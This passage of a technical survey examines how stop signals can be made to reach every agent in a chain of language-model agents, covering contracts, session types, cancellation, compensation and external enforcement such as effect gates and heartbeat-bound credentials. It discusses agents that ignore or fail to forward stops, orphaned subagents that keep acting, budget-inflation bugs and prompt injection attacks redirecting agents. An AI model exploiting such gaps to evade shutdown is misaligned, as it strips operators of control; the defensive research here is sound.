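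For a stop signal, it is clearly better to give up completeness than soundness, even though a sound rule will then fail to certify some chains that do stop. One can still verify such chains, despite Maier's theorem, by examining the pair together or adding more detail to the contracts. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* (Namjoshi and Trefler, 2010) gives a circular rule that is sound and complete if the proof writer can supply extra assertions about the interface. Here, a suitable assertion would be "after the stop, R sends findings only about supplier 4".

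### CONTINUITY: contracts for permitted effects

In *CONTINUITY*, Zheng and Yang (2026) apply contracts to language-model agents to study when separate security controls add up to a secure system. In one of their examples, a gateway approves a payment to "merchant 9", and a later component has to replace that name with a bank account. If the component substitutes an attacker's account, its signature is still valid and the final permit matches the payment exactly.

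They prove that seven conditions are enough to prevent this:

1. Every task begins with a grant of authority from a trusted source.
2. Earlier components guarantee whatever later ones assume.
3. Security-relevant details stay the same, or change only in ways that a trusted party has confirmed.
4. No component expands its own authority, or uses untrusted data in a protected field without a specific release.
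5. The permit and the final effect refer to exactly the same action.
6. Immediately before the effect, the system checks again that the permit is current, unused and not revoked.
7. No effect can bypass this check.

If all seven hold and nobody can break the cryptography, every protected effect has a complete chain of evidence back to the original grant, even if an attacker controls the language model.

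Zheng and Yang tested a prototype on 2,560 simulated attacks, made from 32 kinds of fault in four domains with 20 variations each. The prototype allowed no harmful effects and completed all 700 legitimate tasks. The best incomplete configuration had a policy check at the gateway and a permit for the exact final action, but 65.6% of the attacks still succeeded because nothing verified the changes in between.

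The researchers tested the system without a language model by feeding it the harmful actions directly, which is a fair way to test controls that are supposed to work whatever the model does. But the 20 variations of each fault follow the same template, so the result of zero shows that the prototype handles the listed faults and doesn't measure how often real attacks would succeed.

CONTINUITY covers stopping only in part. If a stop signal revoked the task's grant, the sixth condition would block any later effect, even one with a permit issued before the stop. When Zheng and Yang removed this revocation check, attacks succeeded in four of the 128 combinations of fault and domain. But their simulation checks the permit and carries out the effect in a single step. With a real payment provider, a revocation could arrive after the check and before the payment. None of the seven conditions makes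 an agent halt, so a blocked agent could keep proposing payments indefinitely.

Another of their theorems shows that if a component drops a detail that a later decision depends on, the later component must either refuse to act or risk a wrong decision. Suppose an operator orders a stop on one invoice, and a component on the way to W forwards only the word "stop". W can't tell which invoice to stop, so the safe choice is to stop them all.

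### ContrAgent: contracts that a monitor enforces

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) turns contracts into small programs that monitor an agent's tool calls. The system, ContrAgent, enforces rules such as "no refund before approval" by blocking the first call that would break one. They prove that, for safety guarantees whose assumptions hold throughout a session, the final verdict is a failure exactly when the session already contained a definite violation.

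In one test, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash handled customer-service tasks in seven domains, some of which the written procedures forbade. The results were:

| Method | Forbidden tasks blocked | Permitted tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 32% | 91% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 94% | 64% |
| Second model checks each call | 98% | 24% |
| ContrAgent | 98% | 90% |

The researchers also replayed recorded attacks on 22 models, in which text hidden in e-mails or search results was meant to redirect the agent. ContrAgent reduced the success rate of these attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. Most of the attacks it missed involved no harmful tool call for it to block.

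None of these tests covers stopping, but the contract language could express part of it. "No tool call after a stop, except to forward it" is a safety property, so the monitor could enforce it by blocking calls. The monitor could also enforce "after a stop, the next action is to forward it" by rejecting every other action, but it could not make an idle agent act. "The agent eventually forwards the stop" is weaker still, since the monitor can't report a violation until the session ends.

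ContrAgent's formal model counts an agent's actions, not seconds. The software can record the time, but the formal results don't extend to a contract with a deadline in seconds, such as one with *f* = 1 and *h* = 5 seconds. Xiao and colleagues also leave composing contracts across several agents to future work.

### Contracts that hold with a certain probability

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, doubt that yes-or-no guarantees make sense for a whole language-model system. They argue that both the model and its environment are unpredictable, so a contract should state the probability that it holds. They propose three layers of checks for a single agent. The first compares the agent's plan with the user's instructions and policies, the second checks whether its certification covers the current situation,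 and the third controls its physical actions.

If the layers keep their contracts with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the probability that all three do is at least

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2,

or zero if this is negative. The bound doesn't require the failures to be independent. At 99% per layer, it gives 97%. A more precise figure is the probability that the first layer succeeds, times the probability that the second succeeds *given that* the first has, and so on.

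Bensalem and colleagues derive these bounds but report no experiments, and they acknowledge that estimating the probabilities is an open problem. An agent's steps depend on one another, so a record of its behaviour isn't a set of independent trials. The proposal includes a safe stop for a robot that violates a physical limit, but it doesn't include forwarding a stop from one agent to another. They regard covering several agents as the most important structural extension, once researchers have solved the single-agent problems.

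Forwarding deserves special care in a chain because a failure to forward the stop signal affects every agent further down the line, whereas a failure to halt affects only one. Suppose each agent in a line of 50 independently has a 1% chance of failing to forward the signal. The last agent has only a 0.99⁴⁹, or 61%, chance of receiving it, and on average 10.5 of the 50 agents never receive it. If the operator signalled each agent directly and each signal had a 1% chance of getting lost, an average of 0.5 agents would miss it.

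### Can anyone prove that a language model keeps its contract?

The main objection to the contract view is that the chain derivation depends on its premises, and nobody can currently prove that a language model will forward every stop within a second. Biyani and colleagues found that models fail to comply with a small share of shutdown requests, and no number of successful tests would be a proof.

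The reply is that the model doesn't have to keep the contract, because developers can give the duties to the program around it. This *wrapper* would do four things when a stop arrives:

1. It receives the signal on a channel of its own, without consulting the model.
2. It rejects any further request from the model.
3. It forwards the signal to every subagent on a list that it keeps.
4. It ends the model's process.

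None of these steps depends on what the model outputs, so a proof can treat the model as a source of arbitrary requests, much as Zheng and Yang do. Xiao and colleagues also found some experimental support when they switched to a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The agent with the procedure in its prompt went from blocking 94% of forbidden tasks to blocking 45%, but ContrAgent still blocked 98%. ContrAgent's completion rate for permitted tasks fell from 90% to 68%, because completing tasks does depend on the model.

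The reply is convincing if three conditions hold:

- **The model can start agents and use tools only through the wrapper.** A model that can run arbitrary code might start a process that isn't on the wrapper's list.
- **The wrapper can act while the model is busy.** The computer must also give it enough time to forward the signal within *f* seconds.
- **Every agent in the chain has a wrapper.** Unlike a single gate outside all the agents, a wrapper covers only its own agent. The company can install one for O, R and W, but it has to take a supplier's word for the supplier's agent.

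Such a proof is possible, but neither system has one for its code. Zheng and Yang have not proved that their program, whose core is about 1,500 lines long, matches their formal model, and Xiao and colleagues assume that the agent software reports events faithfully. The four steps above are a much smaller target, and probably easier to verify than McMillan's processor. Even if verified, the wrapper would miss a stop request written in an ordinary e-mail to the agent, and it might cut the model off partway through entering an invoice.

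The assumption about the link would remain, because no proof about software can show how fast a network will be. But engineers can measure network delays, so a probabilistic contract suits the network even if the wrappers have exact ones. If each of the two links in the three-agent chain delivers the signal within two seconds 99.9% of the time, and the wrappers always meet their contracts, all three agents halt within 11 seconds at least 99.8% of the time.

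## The view that it can be built into the language: interrupts, cancellation and session types

The chain contract holds only if every wrapper performs all its duties, and a developer who forgets one forwarding step leaves part of the chain running. A programming language could enforce these duties instead. The developer would describe what the agents do and how they connect, and the language would either make the resulting program stoppable or reject it.

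### An operator for stopping

A *process calculus* is a small mathematical language for describing programs that run side by side. It has a few elementary processes, operators that combine them, and rules for which events a combination can perform. CSP and CCS are two examples. *Operational methods in semantics* (2025) presents a third, the π-calculus, as an extension of CCS in which processes send one another the names of channels. The connections between processes can therefore change during a run, as when O tells R how to reach W.

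In CSP, a stop can be part of the way two processes combine. The *interrupt* of P by Q, written

P △ Q,

behaves like P until Q's first event occurs, and like Q from then on. That event can occur at any point before P finishes, and P can't refuse it. Suppose W repeatedly reads a finding and places an order, so that W = finding → order → W, and let SKIP be the process that does nothing except finish. Then W △ (stop → SKIP) has the trace

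⟨finding, order, finding, stop, ✓⟩,

where ✓ marks successful termination. ⟨finding, stop, order⟩ is not a possible trace, because W no longer exists after "stop". The argument uses no information about W, which could be any process that doesn't itself use the event "stop".

It matters what the interrupt surrounds. In the system

(O ∥ R ∥ W) △ (stop → SKIP)

a single event ends all three agents. If each agent instead has an interrupt of its own, with separate events stop.O, stop.R and stop.W, then ⟨finding, stop.O, order⟩ is a possible trace, and the invoice failure is back.

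Giving the three interrupts one shared "stop" event almost fixes this. But a shared event can occur only if every agent takes part, and in versions of CSP where each process can finish on its own, a finished process can't take part in any event. Once R completes its research, "stop" can never occur and W keeps running. To prevent this, R would have to stay ready for "stop" after its work is done.

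CSP counts a parallel composition as terminated only when every part has terminated, because other work may be waiting for it. In (O ∥ R ∥ W); Audit, the audit begins when all three agents have finished. If O's termination were enough, the audit could begin while W was still placing orders. A dashboard that showed "stopped" as soon as the orchestrator exited would have the same flaw, since other agents could still be running.

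The interrupt around the whole system is a good specification, but no message can end three agents on three machines at the same instant. An implementation has to replace that single event with signals that arrive at different times. Between the first signal and the last, some agents have stopped while others are still sending them messages.

### Typed conversations

Languages with *session types* let a compiler check such conversations. A session type describes one end of a channel: which messages pass through it, and in what order. In the usual notation, "!" means send, "?" means receive, "⊕" is a choice made at this end and "&" a choice made at the other. W and O might have these types:

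W: ?Invoice . ⊕{Paid: End, Query: !Question . ?Answer . End}

O: !Invoice . &{Paid: End, Query: ?Question . !Answer . End}

The two are *dual*, meaning that whenever one end sends, the other receives. The O and W that deadlocked over a confirmation would fail this check, because at one point both were waiting to receive.

Duality protects a single channel, but three agents can still wait for one another in a circle across three channels. Caires and Pfenning (2010) ruled this out by treating session types as propositions of linear logic, in which a proof uses each assumption exactly once. The rule that joins two proofs corresponds to running two processes that share exactly one channel. Any system built only this way cannot deadlock.

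Such a system is always a tree, so no circle of three or more agents waiting on one another can form, as in Brookes and Roscoe's theorem. Duality prevents two agents from getting stuck waiting on each other.

Caires and Pfenning's rule rejects the invoice system because its three agents form a triangle. To satisfy the rule, R would have to send its findings through O. *A New Linear Logic for Deadlock-Free Session-Typed Processes* relaxes the rule by attaching priorities to the types, so the checker can distinguish harmful circles from harmless ones. *Comparing type systems for deadlock freedom* confirms that some deadlock-free processes fall outside the class derived from linear logic.

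None of this lets an operator stop anything. The linear discipline even makes stopping harder, because it requires each agent to finish every conversation.

### Cancelling a conversation

In *Exceptional Asynchronous Session Types*, Fowler, Lindley and colleagues (2019) show how a login server can fail to meet this obligation. The server receives a password and looks it up in a database. If the lookup raises an error, the error handler never finishes the conversation with the client, so a strict compiler rejects the program. The programmer could add an "internal error" branch to the protocol, but every possible point of failure would need one.

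An *affine* type system requires each channel end to be used at most once instead of exactly once, so a program may simply drop a conversation. Fowler and colleagues object that a programmer then gets no warning about an unfinished protocol, and that the other party may wait forever. They build on a remedy by Mostrous and Vasconcelos (2014), which has three rules:

- A process can explicitly cancel its end of a channel.
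- If a communication can't succeed because the other end has been cancelled, the process that attempts it gets an exception.
- If an exception puts further channel ends out of reach, the system cancels those too.

Suppose the operator stops O, which cancels its channel to W. W gets an exception when it tries to read the next invoice. If W has no handler for it, the system cancels W's remaining channels. R then gets an exception when it next waits for W, so the stop reaches R without anyone writing a forwarding step.

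Mostrous and Vasconcelos assumed that each message is sent and received at the same moment. Fowler and colleagues allow messages to wait in a buffer, which suits agents on different machines, and let one handler cover several communications. Buffering means that O might send W the channel end on which R expects an answer, and W might cancel before reading the message. The system then has to cancel that channel end too, or R will be left waiting. Fowler and colleagues prove that their core language handles such cases without deadlock and that every program in it terminates. They also added these features to Links, a language for web applications, and used it to write a chat server that handles users disconnecting.

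Under all these rules, an agent learns of a cancellation only when it next uses a channel, so a long tool call can delay the stop. The same delay can happen when stop signals have priority.

### What the multiparty theorem guarantees

*Stay Safe under Panic* (Lagaillardie, Neykova and Yoshida, 2022) extends cancellation to conversations among several parties in the programming language Rust. A developer can write one global protocol, and a tool derives a type for each role from it. Each process holds a bundle of channels, one for every other process. When a process cancels, its whole bundle closes. Any process that then tries to receive on one of those channels gets an error and closes its own bundle. Cancelling a second time has no effect, so a cancellation that loops back to an earlier process does no harm.

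Their cancellation theorem concerns an *initial program* Q, which must meet these conditions:

- Q has one process for each role in a single global protocol, and the types come from that protocol.
- Each process plays only its own role in that one session.
- Every repeating procedure consists of a "try" block and a "catch" block, and the catch block calls no further procedures. Normal work may therefore go on forever, but cleaning up can't.
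- Q contains no cancellation signal at the start.

Write →* for "can reach, in some number of steps" and 0 for the state in which every process has ended. The theorem is then:

If Q →* P′, and P′ contains a signal that kills the session, then P′ →* 0.

This guarantees only that at least one possible continuation ends every process. Lagaillardie and colleagues point out that a program might still fail to terminate after a cancellation. They expect fair scheduling to rule this out, but leave the proof to future work.

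A guarantee that a way to end exists is much weaker than a guarantee that the process will end. A corollary establishes the weaker guarantee for any state in which a process is about to attempt a communication that could time out, even if nobody has cancelled anything, so a chain that is still paying invoices can satisfy it. The existence of a way to end is also not a property of a single run, so it is neither a safety nor a liveness property. An operator who wants W to halt needs the stronger result about fair scheduling, and in practice a deadline as well.

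Lagaillardie and colleagues call the overhead negligible compared with Rust's ordinary channels. Their measurements support this for cancellation itself, which barely slowed their multiparty programs. But the multiparty channels took about 6.5 times as long as plain ones in a 500-round exchange between two processes, and about 12 times as long when 20 processes all messaged one another. This would hardly matter for language-model agents, because the communication in each of eleven example protocols took at most 18 milliseconds, far less than a typical model call.

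The fixed list of roles is a more serious restriction. The example protocols have at most five participants, because a single protocol for more can become unmanageable. An orchestrator that decides during a run how many subagents to start needs types that can describe any number of similar workers, and the system doesn't have such types yet.

Cancellation also needs some surviving software to close the channels, and there is none if W's machine loses power. *Generalised Multiparty Session Types with Crash-Stop Failures* (Barwell, Scalas and colleagues, 2022) assumes any process can crash at any time unless the developer declares it reliable, and uses a model checker to test whether the remaining processes can handle the crash. *Crash-Stop Failures in Asynchronous Multiparty Session Types* (2023) adds branches for crashes to the protocol itself. R's type could then specify that R returns the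 invoice to O if W crashes.

The supervisor can't tell from a crash branch whether W crashed or an operator stopped it. *Session Types with Explicit Exceptions* describes types that record whether either side might cancel, and with which kind of exception. If "stopped by the operator" and "database error" were two such kinds, the compiler could require the supervisor's programmer to treat them differently.

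### Links, scopes and killed tasks

Programmers already have simpler tools for spreading a stop. In the programming language Erlang, two processes can be *linked*. When one exits abnormally, the runtime sends the other an exit signal, which kills it too unless its code turns such signals into ordinary messages. But if O obeys a stop by exiting with the reason "normal", W keeps running. O should instead exit with a reason such as "shutdown", which does bring down linked processes. Erlang's supervisors can be set to treat "shutdown" as deliberate and restart a worker only after other abnormal exits, so the unwanted replacement W′ would never start.

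*Structured concurrency* ties each task to a block of code, its scope. The scope can't end until all tasks started in it have ended, and cancelling it cancels them all. A subagent therefore can't outlive its parent's scope, which is close to CSP's rule for termination. The drawback is that O can't finish while W ignores a cancellation. This is probably better than letting O finish first, since an operator can see that O is stuck but may never notice that W is still running.

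Khan objects that these tools help new agent frameworks more than existing ones, which would need a new foundation for running tasks. He adds that Erlang's supervision handles crashes only inside one trusted runtime. Links and scopes do not reach the payment queue or a supplier's agent.

Killing a task can also damage whatever it shares with others. If W is killed while changing a shared queue, the queue may freeze for every other worker. Flatt and Findler (2004) call an abstraction *kill-safe* if its remaining users can carry on after one of them is killed. In their design, a manager thread manages the shared object and stays alive as long as any of the object's users does.

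This keeps the queue working when W dies, but it also keeps W's last order in effect. Kill-safety protects the survivors' work, whereas a stop is meant to end the stopped task's work. The queue can do both only if it records which task each order belongs to.

### When stopping halfway is worse

CSP's interrupt can cut W off between any two events. Suppose W has taken 100 out of one account but not yet paid it into another. Halting there may do more harm than finishing. The designer can delay the stop until the transfer is complete, or let W halt and then reverse the first step.

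Either way, an effect follows the stop, which violates the original safety property. A practical version has to allow effects after the stop, but only those that complete or reverse work on a fixed list. The developer should write that list in advance, because a language model that could decide during the run what counts as tidying up could treat almost any further action as tidying up.

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) gave a general scheme for reversing long jobs, called *sagas*. A job consists of steps T₁, …, Tₙ, and each step that might need reversing has a *compensation* Cᵢ. The system guarantees one of two outcomes:

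T₁ T₂ … Tₙ, or T₁ … Tⱼ Cⱼ … C₁.

Suppose W reserves part of the budget, pays the supplier and then e-mails a receipt. If a stop arrives after the payment, W asks for a refund and then releases the reservation. A compensation doesn't restore the earlier state exactly, since the supplier may refuse the refund and W can't unsend an e-mail.

*Compensating CSP*, developed by Butler, Hoare and Ferreira (2005), builds this into the calculus. A ÷ B means "do A, and record B as its compensation". If a sequence of such pairs is interrupted, the compensations run in reverse order. An interruption takes effect only where a process explicitly yields. W could yield between invoices but not halfway through a transfer.

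Agent software offers little support for this so far. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, which defines a shutdown phase but no reversal, as *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) points out. Each developer would have to supply the compensations as ordinary tools.

Even if every agent halts in a state that is safe for that agent, the joint state may be wrong. Suppose W takes 100 out of account A, and a second worker, V, pays it into account B. Each worker completes any operation it has begun before it halts. The outcome depends on when each receives the stop:

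| Course of events | Account A | Account B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transfer | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| W and V both finish | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| W withdraws, then both halt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| W withdraws and then reverses it, but V still pays | 100 | 100 | 200 |

In the last two rows, neither worker has left an operation half done, so checking each worker for unfinished operations would find nothing wrong. The two need a joint rule, for example that W may reverse the withdrawal only after V has confirmed that it has not paid and will not. V must then be able to answer W after the stop, so it can't shut down as soon as the signal arrives.

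### Putting language-model agents under a protocol

A compiler can't type-check a language model, so systems that apply session types to agents enforce the protocol at runtime on the software around the model.

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) does this by changing which tools the model can see. A refund agent starts with only the tool for checking a customer's identity and gets the tool for proposing a refund after that check succeeds. The library rejects any other call before it takes effect.

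Sikaroudi tested this on 50 airline tasks with a policy that requires an explicit "yes" before any change to a booking. Simulated customers were told to push back the first time the agent asked for confirmation. A standard agent made changes without a "yes" in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5 and in 13 of 50 with GPT-4.1, while the Concordat agent never did. With Haiku, the Concordat agent completed 105 runs and the standard agent 112. With GPT-4.1, they completed 22 and 20. Neither difference was statistically significant.

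The count of zero violations was guaranteed, because the same keyword test both unlocked the tools and counted the violations. The test would also accept "yes, but not that one" as confirmation. The more informative result is how often the standard agent broke a rule in its prompt, and how hard these violations were to detect. In one set of runs, 8 of the 13 tasks in which the agent made an unconfirmed change still received full marks, because the bookings ended up as expected.

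A developer could add a final state called "stopped", in which the model has no tools. But Concordat lets a person decide only at steps the model has requested, and an operator's stop isn't among the ways a run can end, so the library would need a separate way to receive the stop. Concordat also checks new versions of an agent against the original and rejects any that could take a shortcut around its protocol. It doesn't require them to keep every choice the original had, so a new version could presumably drop the stop.

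Concordat's budgets may be more useful for chains. When an agent hands over work, the subagent's budget comes out of its parent's. If the root agent has ten tool calls, it and all its descendants can make only ten between them. This is the kind of shrinking quantity that a proof of termination needs, and it limits the chain even if no stop signal arrives. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own budget by handing over work, but Sikaroudi fixed this in the next version.

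*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) covers workflows with several agents. Its system, ZipperGen, derives a program for each agent from one description of the whole workflow. It treats every model call, tool call and human decision as a black box with typed inputs and outputs. A machine-checked proof shows that the derived programs can't deadlock, in the sense that every partial run can be extended to a complete one.

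In ZipperGen, each loop has an owner that decides whether to repeat it, and the derived code sends that decision to every other agent in the loop. The same messages could carry a stop signal. If O owns a loop that continues "while invoices remain and nobody has ordered a stop", ZipperGen generates the messages that tell R and W to leave the loop, so no developer can forget to write them.

Such a stop takes effect only between rounds, because the workflow language has no interrupt. The proof also assumes that every loop ends and every call returns. If O is waiting for W and W's model call never returns, O never checks the loop's condition again. Bollig and colleagues leave calls that never return, and timeouts, to future work.

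ZipperGen can also save a workflow's history and continue from it after a restart. Killing the process therefore only pauses the workflow, unless the saved history includes the stop.

A model can write the workflow during a run, and the guarantee against deadlock still applies if the result passes ZipperGen's checks. In a small test with arithmetic problems, GPT-4.1 produced an acceptable workflow on the first attempt in all ten cases, but only six of the workflows gave the right answer. The checks cover how the agents coordinate, not whether the task itself makes sense. A compensation written by a model could likewise run in the right order but refund the wrong customer.

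*XFlow* (2026) compiles a protocol document into software that controls agents' tools and manages recovery. *Specification-Guided Synthesis of Deadlock-Free Communication Protocol Refinements with Large Language Models* (2026) uses session types to constrain models that write new variants of a protocol.

A typed wrapper can therefore enforce which tools the model can reach and in what order, and determine whether a closed channel produces an error, but it can't guarantee that a tool stops once it has started. The runtime in *Agentao* (2026), for example, passes cancellations on to tools that support them, so a tool without such support may run to completion. After a cancelled call, the runtime also instructs the model not to try the same action another way, but it relies on the model to comply.

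This approach also doesn't cover agents that run code from outside the protocol. Languages that derive all participants' programs from one description are called *choreographic*, and Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pact* that these languages assume the participants cooperate. A choreography specifies what a buyer and a seller should send each other, but gives neither a reason to do it. Pact adds the participants' choices and preferences, so that a designer can analyse the protocol as a game and check whether taking part is worthwhile. A company can compile O, R and W from one description, but a supplier runs its own code. If the supplier's agent earns money by finishing a job, a "stop" branch in the shared protocol does not make it stop.

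## The view that agents should not be relied on: enforcing the stop from outside

A supplier's agent may ignore every stop it receives, but it can't move the company's money unless the company's bank accepts the order. The fourth view holds that if every effect has to pass a point the agents don't control, the operator can stop the effects there, however the agents behave. On this view, it is a mistake to look for agents whose shutdownability composes, because the guarantee shouldn't depend on the agents. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) takes this position on agents that rewrite and copy themselves. It calls for a check at the moment each effect is committed, because "a cooperative process promise is insufficient".

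Some composition remains, but it is over exits instead of agents. Suppose effects can leave the system through *m* exits, such as a bank account and a mail server. Each exit lets nothing through once the stop has reached it, and the stop reaches exit *j* within lⱼ seconds. Then no effect leaves later than

max(l₁, …, lₘ)

seconds after the stop. In the contract for a line of agents, every agent added its own delay, so the fiftieth could run for 152 seconds. Here only the slowest exit counts. If the operator's signal reaches both exits within two seconds, the effects end within two seconds, whether there are 50 agents or 5,000.

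This reasoning assumes *complete mediation*, meaning every effect must pass the check. Engineers have built effect gates, credentials that lapse unless someone renews them, and switches that cut agents off from their models.

### SoundGate's four rules

Khan found that the pause, cancel and timeout functions of common agent frameworks let some effects through, and then built SoundGate, an effect gate that runs as a separate program. Before each effect, a tool sends SoundGate a request, and the tool acts only if the answer is "release". The request identifies the run, specifies whether a person must approve the effect, and includes a key for the effect, such as "pay invoice 17", which stays the same if the software tries again.

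SoundGate handles each request in a fixed order:

1. If the operator has cancelled the run, it refuses (*fence on cancel*).
2. If it has already released this effect, it refuses (*no duplicate on replay*).
3. If a person has rejected this effect, it refuses (*rejection cancels*).
4. If the effect needs approval, it holds the effect until someone decides (*hold until decided*).
5. Otherwise it releases the effect.

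Cancelling a run also drops any effects that SoundGate is holding for it.

Suppose O, R and W all work under the run "July invoices", and the gate stands between the payment queue and the bank. When the operator cancels the run, the gate blocks both payments, even though W is still running and the queue hasn't been notified. If a supervisor starts a replacement for W under the same run, the gate blocks its payments too. But if W had its own run, cancelling O's run wouldn't affect it. The software that starts subagents therefore has to pass on the run's name every time.

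The rule against duplicates helps with timeouts, since O can resend an invoice after a false alarm without W paying it twice. But if the software generates a new key for each attempt, SoundGate can't recognise the duplicate.

Khan argues that a component like this is hard to avoid. Suppose two branches of one step run at the same time, and a request for approval pauses only its own branch. Unless something outside the step's own schedule controls when effects go out, either the other branch waits too, which gives up the parallel work, or its effect can go out before the person decides. A framework could include that component itself, but an external one works with several frameworks and doesn't depend on each of them staying fixed from version to version.

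### What Khan verified and tested

Khan used four tools to check the part of the gate that makes decisions:

| Tool | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verus | A model of the gate handling one request at a time | All 11 items proved |
| TLC | Every order of events, for up to four runs with three keys each | 74.8 million states, no violation |
| TLAPS | The same model with any number of runs and keys | All 68 proof obligations proved |
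| Loom | The gate's actual code, with two threads competing | Three scenarios, no failures |

The first three tools examined a model, which might differ from the program. Khan ran the same 12 million random operations on both, and the results matched every time. They also matched for all 14,580 possible transitions in a small case with two runs and two keys. This testing is very thorough, but it does not prove that the program matches the model.

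The effort also revealed two bugs. In one, a tool could resubmit a held effect with the approval requirement switched off. The gate would release it, and a later approval could release it again. In the other, a late rejection left an effect recorded as both released and rejected.

Khan then put SoundGate behind six frameworks: LangGraph for Python, LangGraph for JavaScript, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The gate blocked the unwanted effect in all 15 combinations of framework and failure that needed repair, and it still released legitimate effects. The tools in each framework reached the gate through one shared wrapper of 22 lines in Python or 42 in JavaScript, and Khan did not change any framework's source code. Khan acknowledges that most of the work in a real company would be finding every tool that has to go through the wrapper.

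Khan measured the delay the gate adds by running 20 simulated customer-service conversations with it and 20 without. The gate released all 20 changes the agent tried to make, adding a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds per change in conversations that lasted about 37 seconds. It approved each change immediately, so this figure excludes the time a person would take to decide. The delay rises to around 10 milliseconds if the gate saves each decision to disk before responding.

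SoundGate's rules apply to its answers, but the tool acts a moment later. If W receives a release, its computer freezes for three seconds, and the operator cancels the run during the freeze, W will still pay. In Zhu and Wang's design, a broker checks an agent's authority and reserves or commits the effect in a single indivisible operation. A company using SoundGate could get closer to this by having a trusted program beside the gate make the payments.

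### Credentials that lapse

A gate can enforce a stop only after it receives the stop signal. Expiring credentials need no such signal, because agents lose their authority unless someone keeps renewing it. They are meant for a failure that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes, in which someone terminates a supervising agent and its subagents keep running unseen. With an ordinary access token, such a subagent might keep its access for an hour.

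Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, ties each subagent's credential to regular signs of life from its parent:

1. Every ten seconds, the parent signs a *heartbeat* containing the number of the current ten-second interval.
2. The subagent attaches the latest heartbeat to each request and signs the whole.
3. The service that receives the request checks the signatures and rejects any heartbeat more than three intervals old. It needs only its own clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key.
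4. When the operator stops the parent, the heartbeats end, and the subagent's requests soon start to fail.

Suppose O signs heartbeat number 10 at 100 seconds and the operator stops it immediately afterwards. The service accepts that heartbeat during intervals 10, 11, 12 and 13, so O's subagents can act until 140 seconds, or 40 seconds after the stop. If the operator stops O at 109.9 seconds instead, they have only 30.1 seconds left. In general, an orphan can act for at most

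Wₘₐₓ + Δh + ε,

where Wₘₐₓ is the greatest age the service accepts (30 seconds), Δh is the interval between heartbeats (10 seconds) and ε is the largest difference between the clocks. If the clocks differ by up to a second, the limit is 41 seconds.

For deeper trees, the limit depends on whose heartbeats the service checks. Deochake says the work of checking grows with depth, which suggests one heartbeat for each ancestor. If so, when O stops sending heartbeats, every level is disabled within the same 40 seconds. But the published algorithm checks only the direct parent. If W had created a helper, H, W could keep signing heartbeats for H after O had stopped, and H would never lapse.

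To close this gap, the software that signs W's heartbeats could stop signing once O's go stale. The delays would then add up, so W would lose access within 40 seconds, H within 80, and an agent *k* levels below O within 40*k* seconds. In a tree of unlimited depth, the delay would again have no fixed limit, and if W controlled its own signing software, the guarantee would again depend on W. Checking every ancestor is better, even if it takes a few more signatures.

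Deochake's tests fit that stricter version. In a tree of 49 agents on four levels, configured for a 20-second limit, all 48 agents below the root lost access within 16 seconds after the root died. In another test, five workers running on GPT-4o-mini lost their orchestrator. With ordinary one-hour tokens, they made 175 more tool calls in the 45 seconds before the test ended. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in about 12 seconds and none after that, though 48 is still a lot if the calls send money.

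The results of using a credential may also remain after it expires. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that a token may already have been used to create another token or start a job that no longer needs it. For example, if the queue pays under its own credential, W's queued order goes through no matter how quickly W's credential expires.

An agent with several parents can be harder to stop. *VERA* (2026), a system for withdrawing delegated authority, requires an agent to stay active if another party entitled to authorise it has also done so. That seems right when one department withdraws from a shared project. But in an emergency, the operator would have to cut every path of delegation, including any that another company controls.

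The loss of heartbeats can also trigger a real halt. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which one hardware device signed the heartbeats for 16 processes of a scientific computing job. When the researchers detached the device, the system killed all 16 processes, the first after 293 milliseconds.

### Forty seconds or fifty operations?

A credential that expires after a set number of seconds lets a fast agent do far more than a slow one. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, proposes limiting the number of operations instead. Each credential is good for *n* operations, after which the agent must ask for a new one. The authority refuses if it has revoked the agent's access. An agent that performs *v* operations per second under a credential lasting *T* seconds can perform up to *v* × *T* operations after the revocation. With a limit on operations,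 it can perform at most *n*, however fast it is.

Parakhin simulated an agent that performs 100 operations in each time step and loses its authority at the start:

| Method | Operations after revocation |
|---|---|
| Credential expires after 60 steps | 6,000 |
| Agent checks for revocation every 23 steps | 2,400 |
| Authority notifies the agent, with a delay of 5 steps | 500 |
| Credential expires after 50 operations | 50 |

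These results are products of the settings, as Parakhin's formulas predict, so the factor of 120 between the first and last rows reflects the choice of 60 steps and 50 operations. In a second simulation, with ten slower agents on three levels, the methods differed much less. The average was 14.9 operations with notification, 29.9 with a time limit, 32.3 with a limit on operations and 35.3 with periodic checks.

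For a slow agent, a time limit can be stricter than a limit on the number of operations. If W pays 500 invoices a day, a 40-second limit allows an average of 0.2 payments after a stop. A limit of 50 operations allows up to 50 payments, over as much as 2.4 hours. The two limits are equally strict at 1.25 operations per second. A credential could have both limits and expire when it reaches either one.

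The limit on operations applies to each credential separately, so a chain can multiply it. A tree of 121 agents with 50 operations each could perform 6,050 after a stop. Zhu and Wang describe the same problem with money. If an agent that may spend 100 units makes two copies of itself and each inherits the limit, the copies can spend 200 between them.

The remedy is to divide the budget instead of copying it, as Sikaroudi's Concordat does. *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents that create other agents, likewise treats a subagent's budget as a loan and refuses any loan larger than what the parent has left. Zhu and Wang also keep a central record of which agent created which. When the operator revokes one agent's authority, all its descendants lose theirs, including any that are offline at the time or start later.

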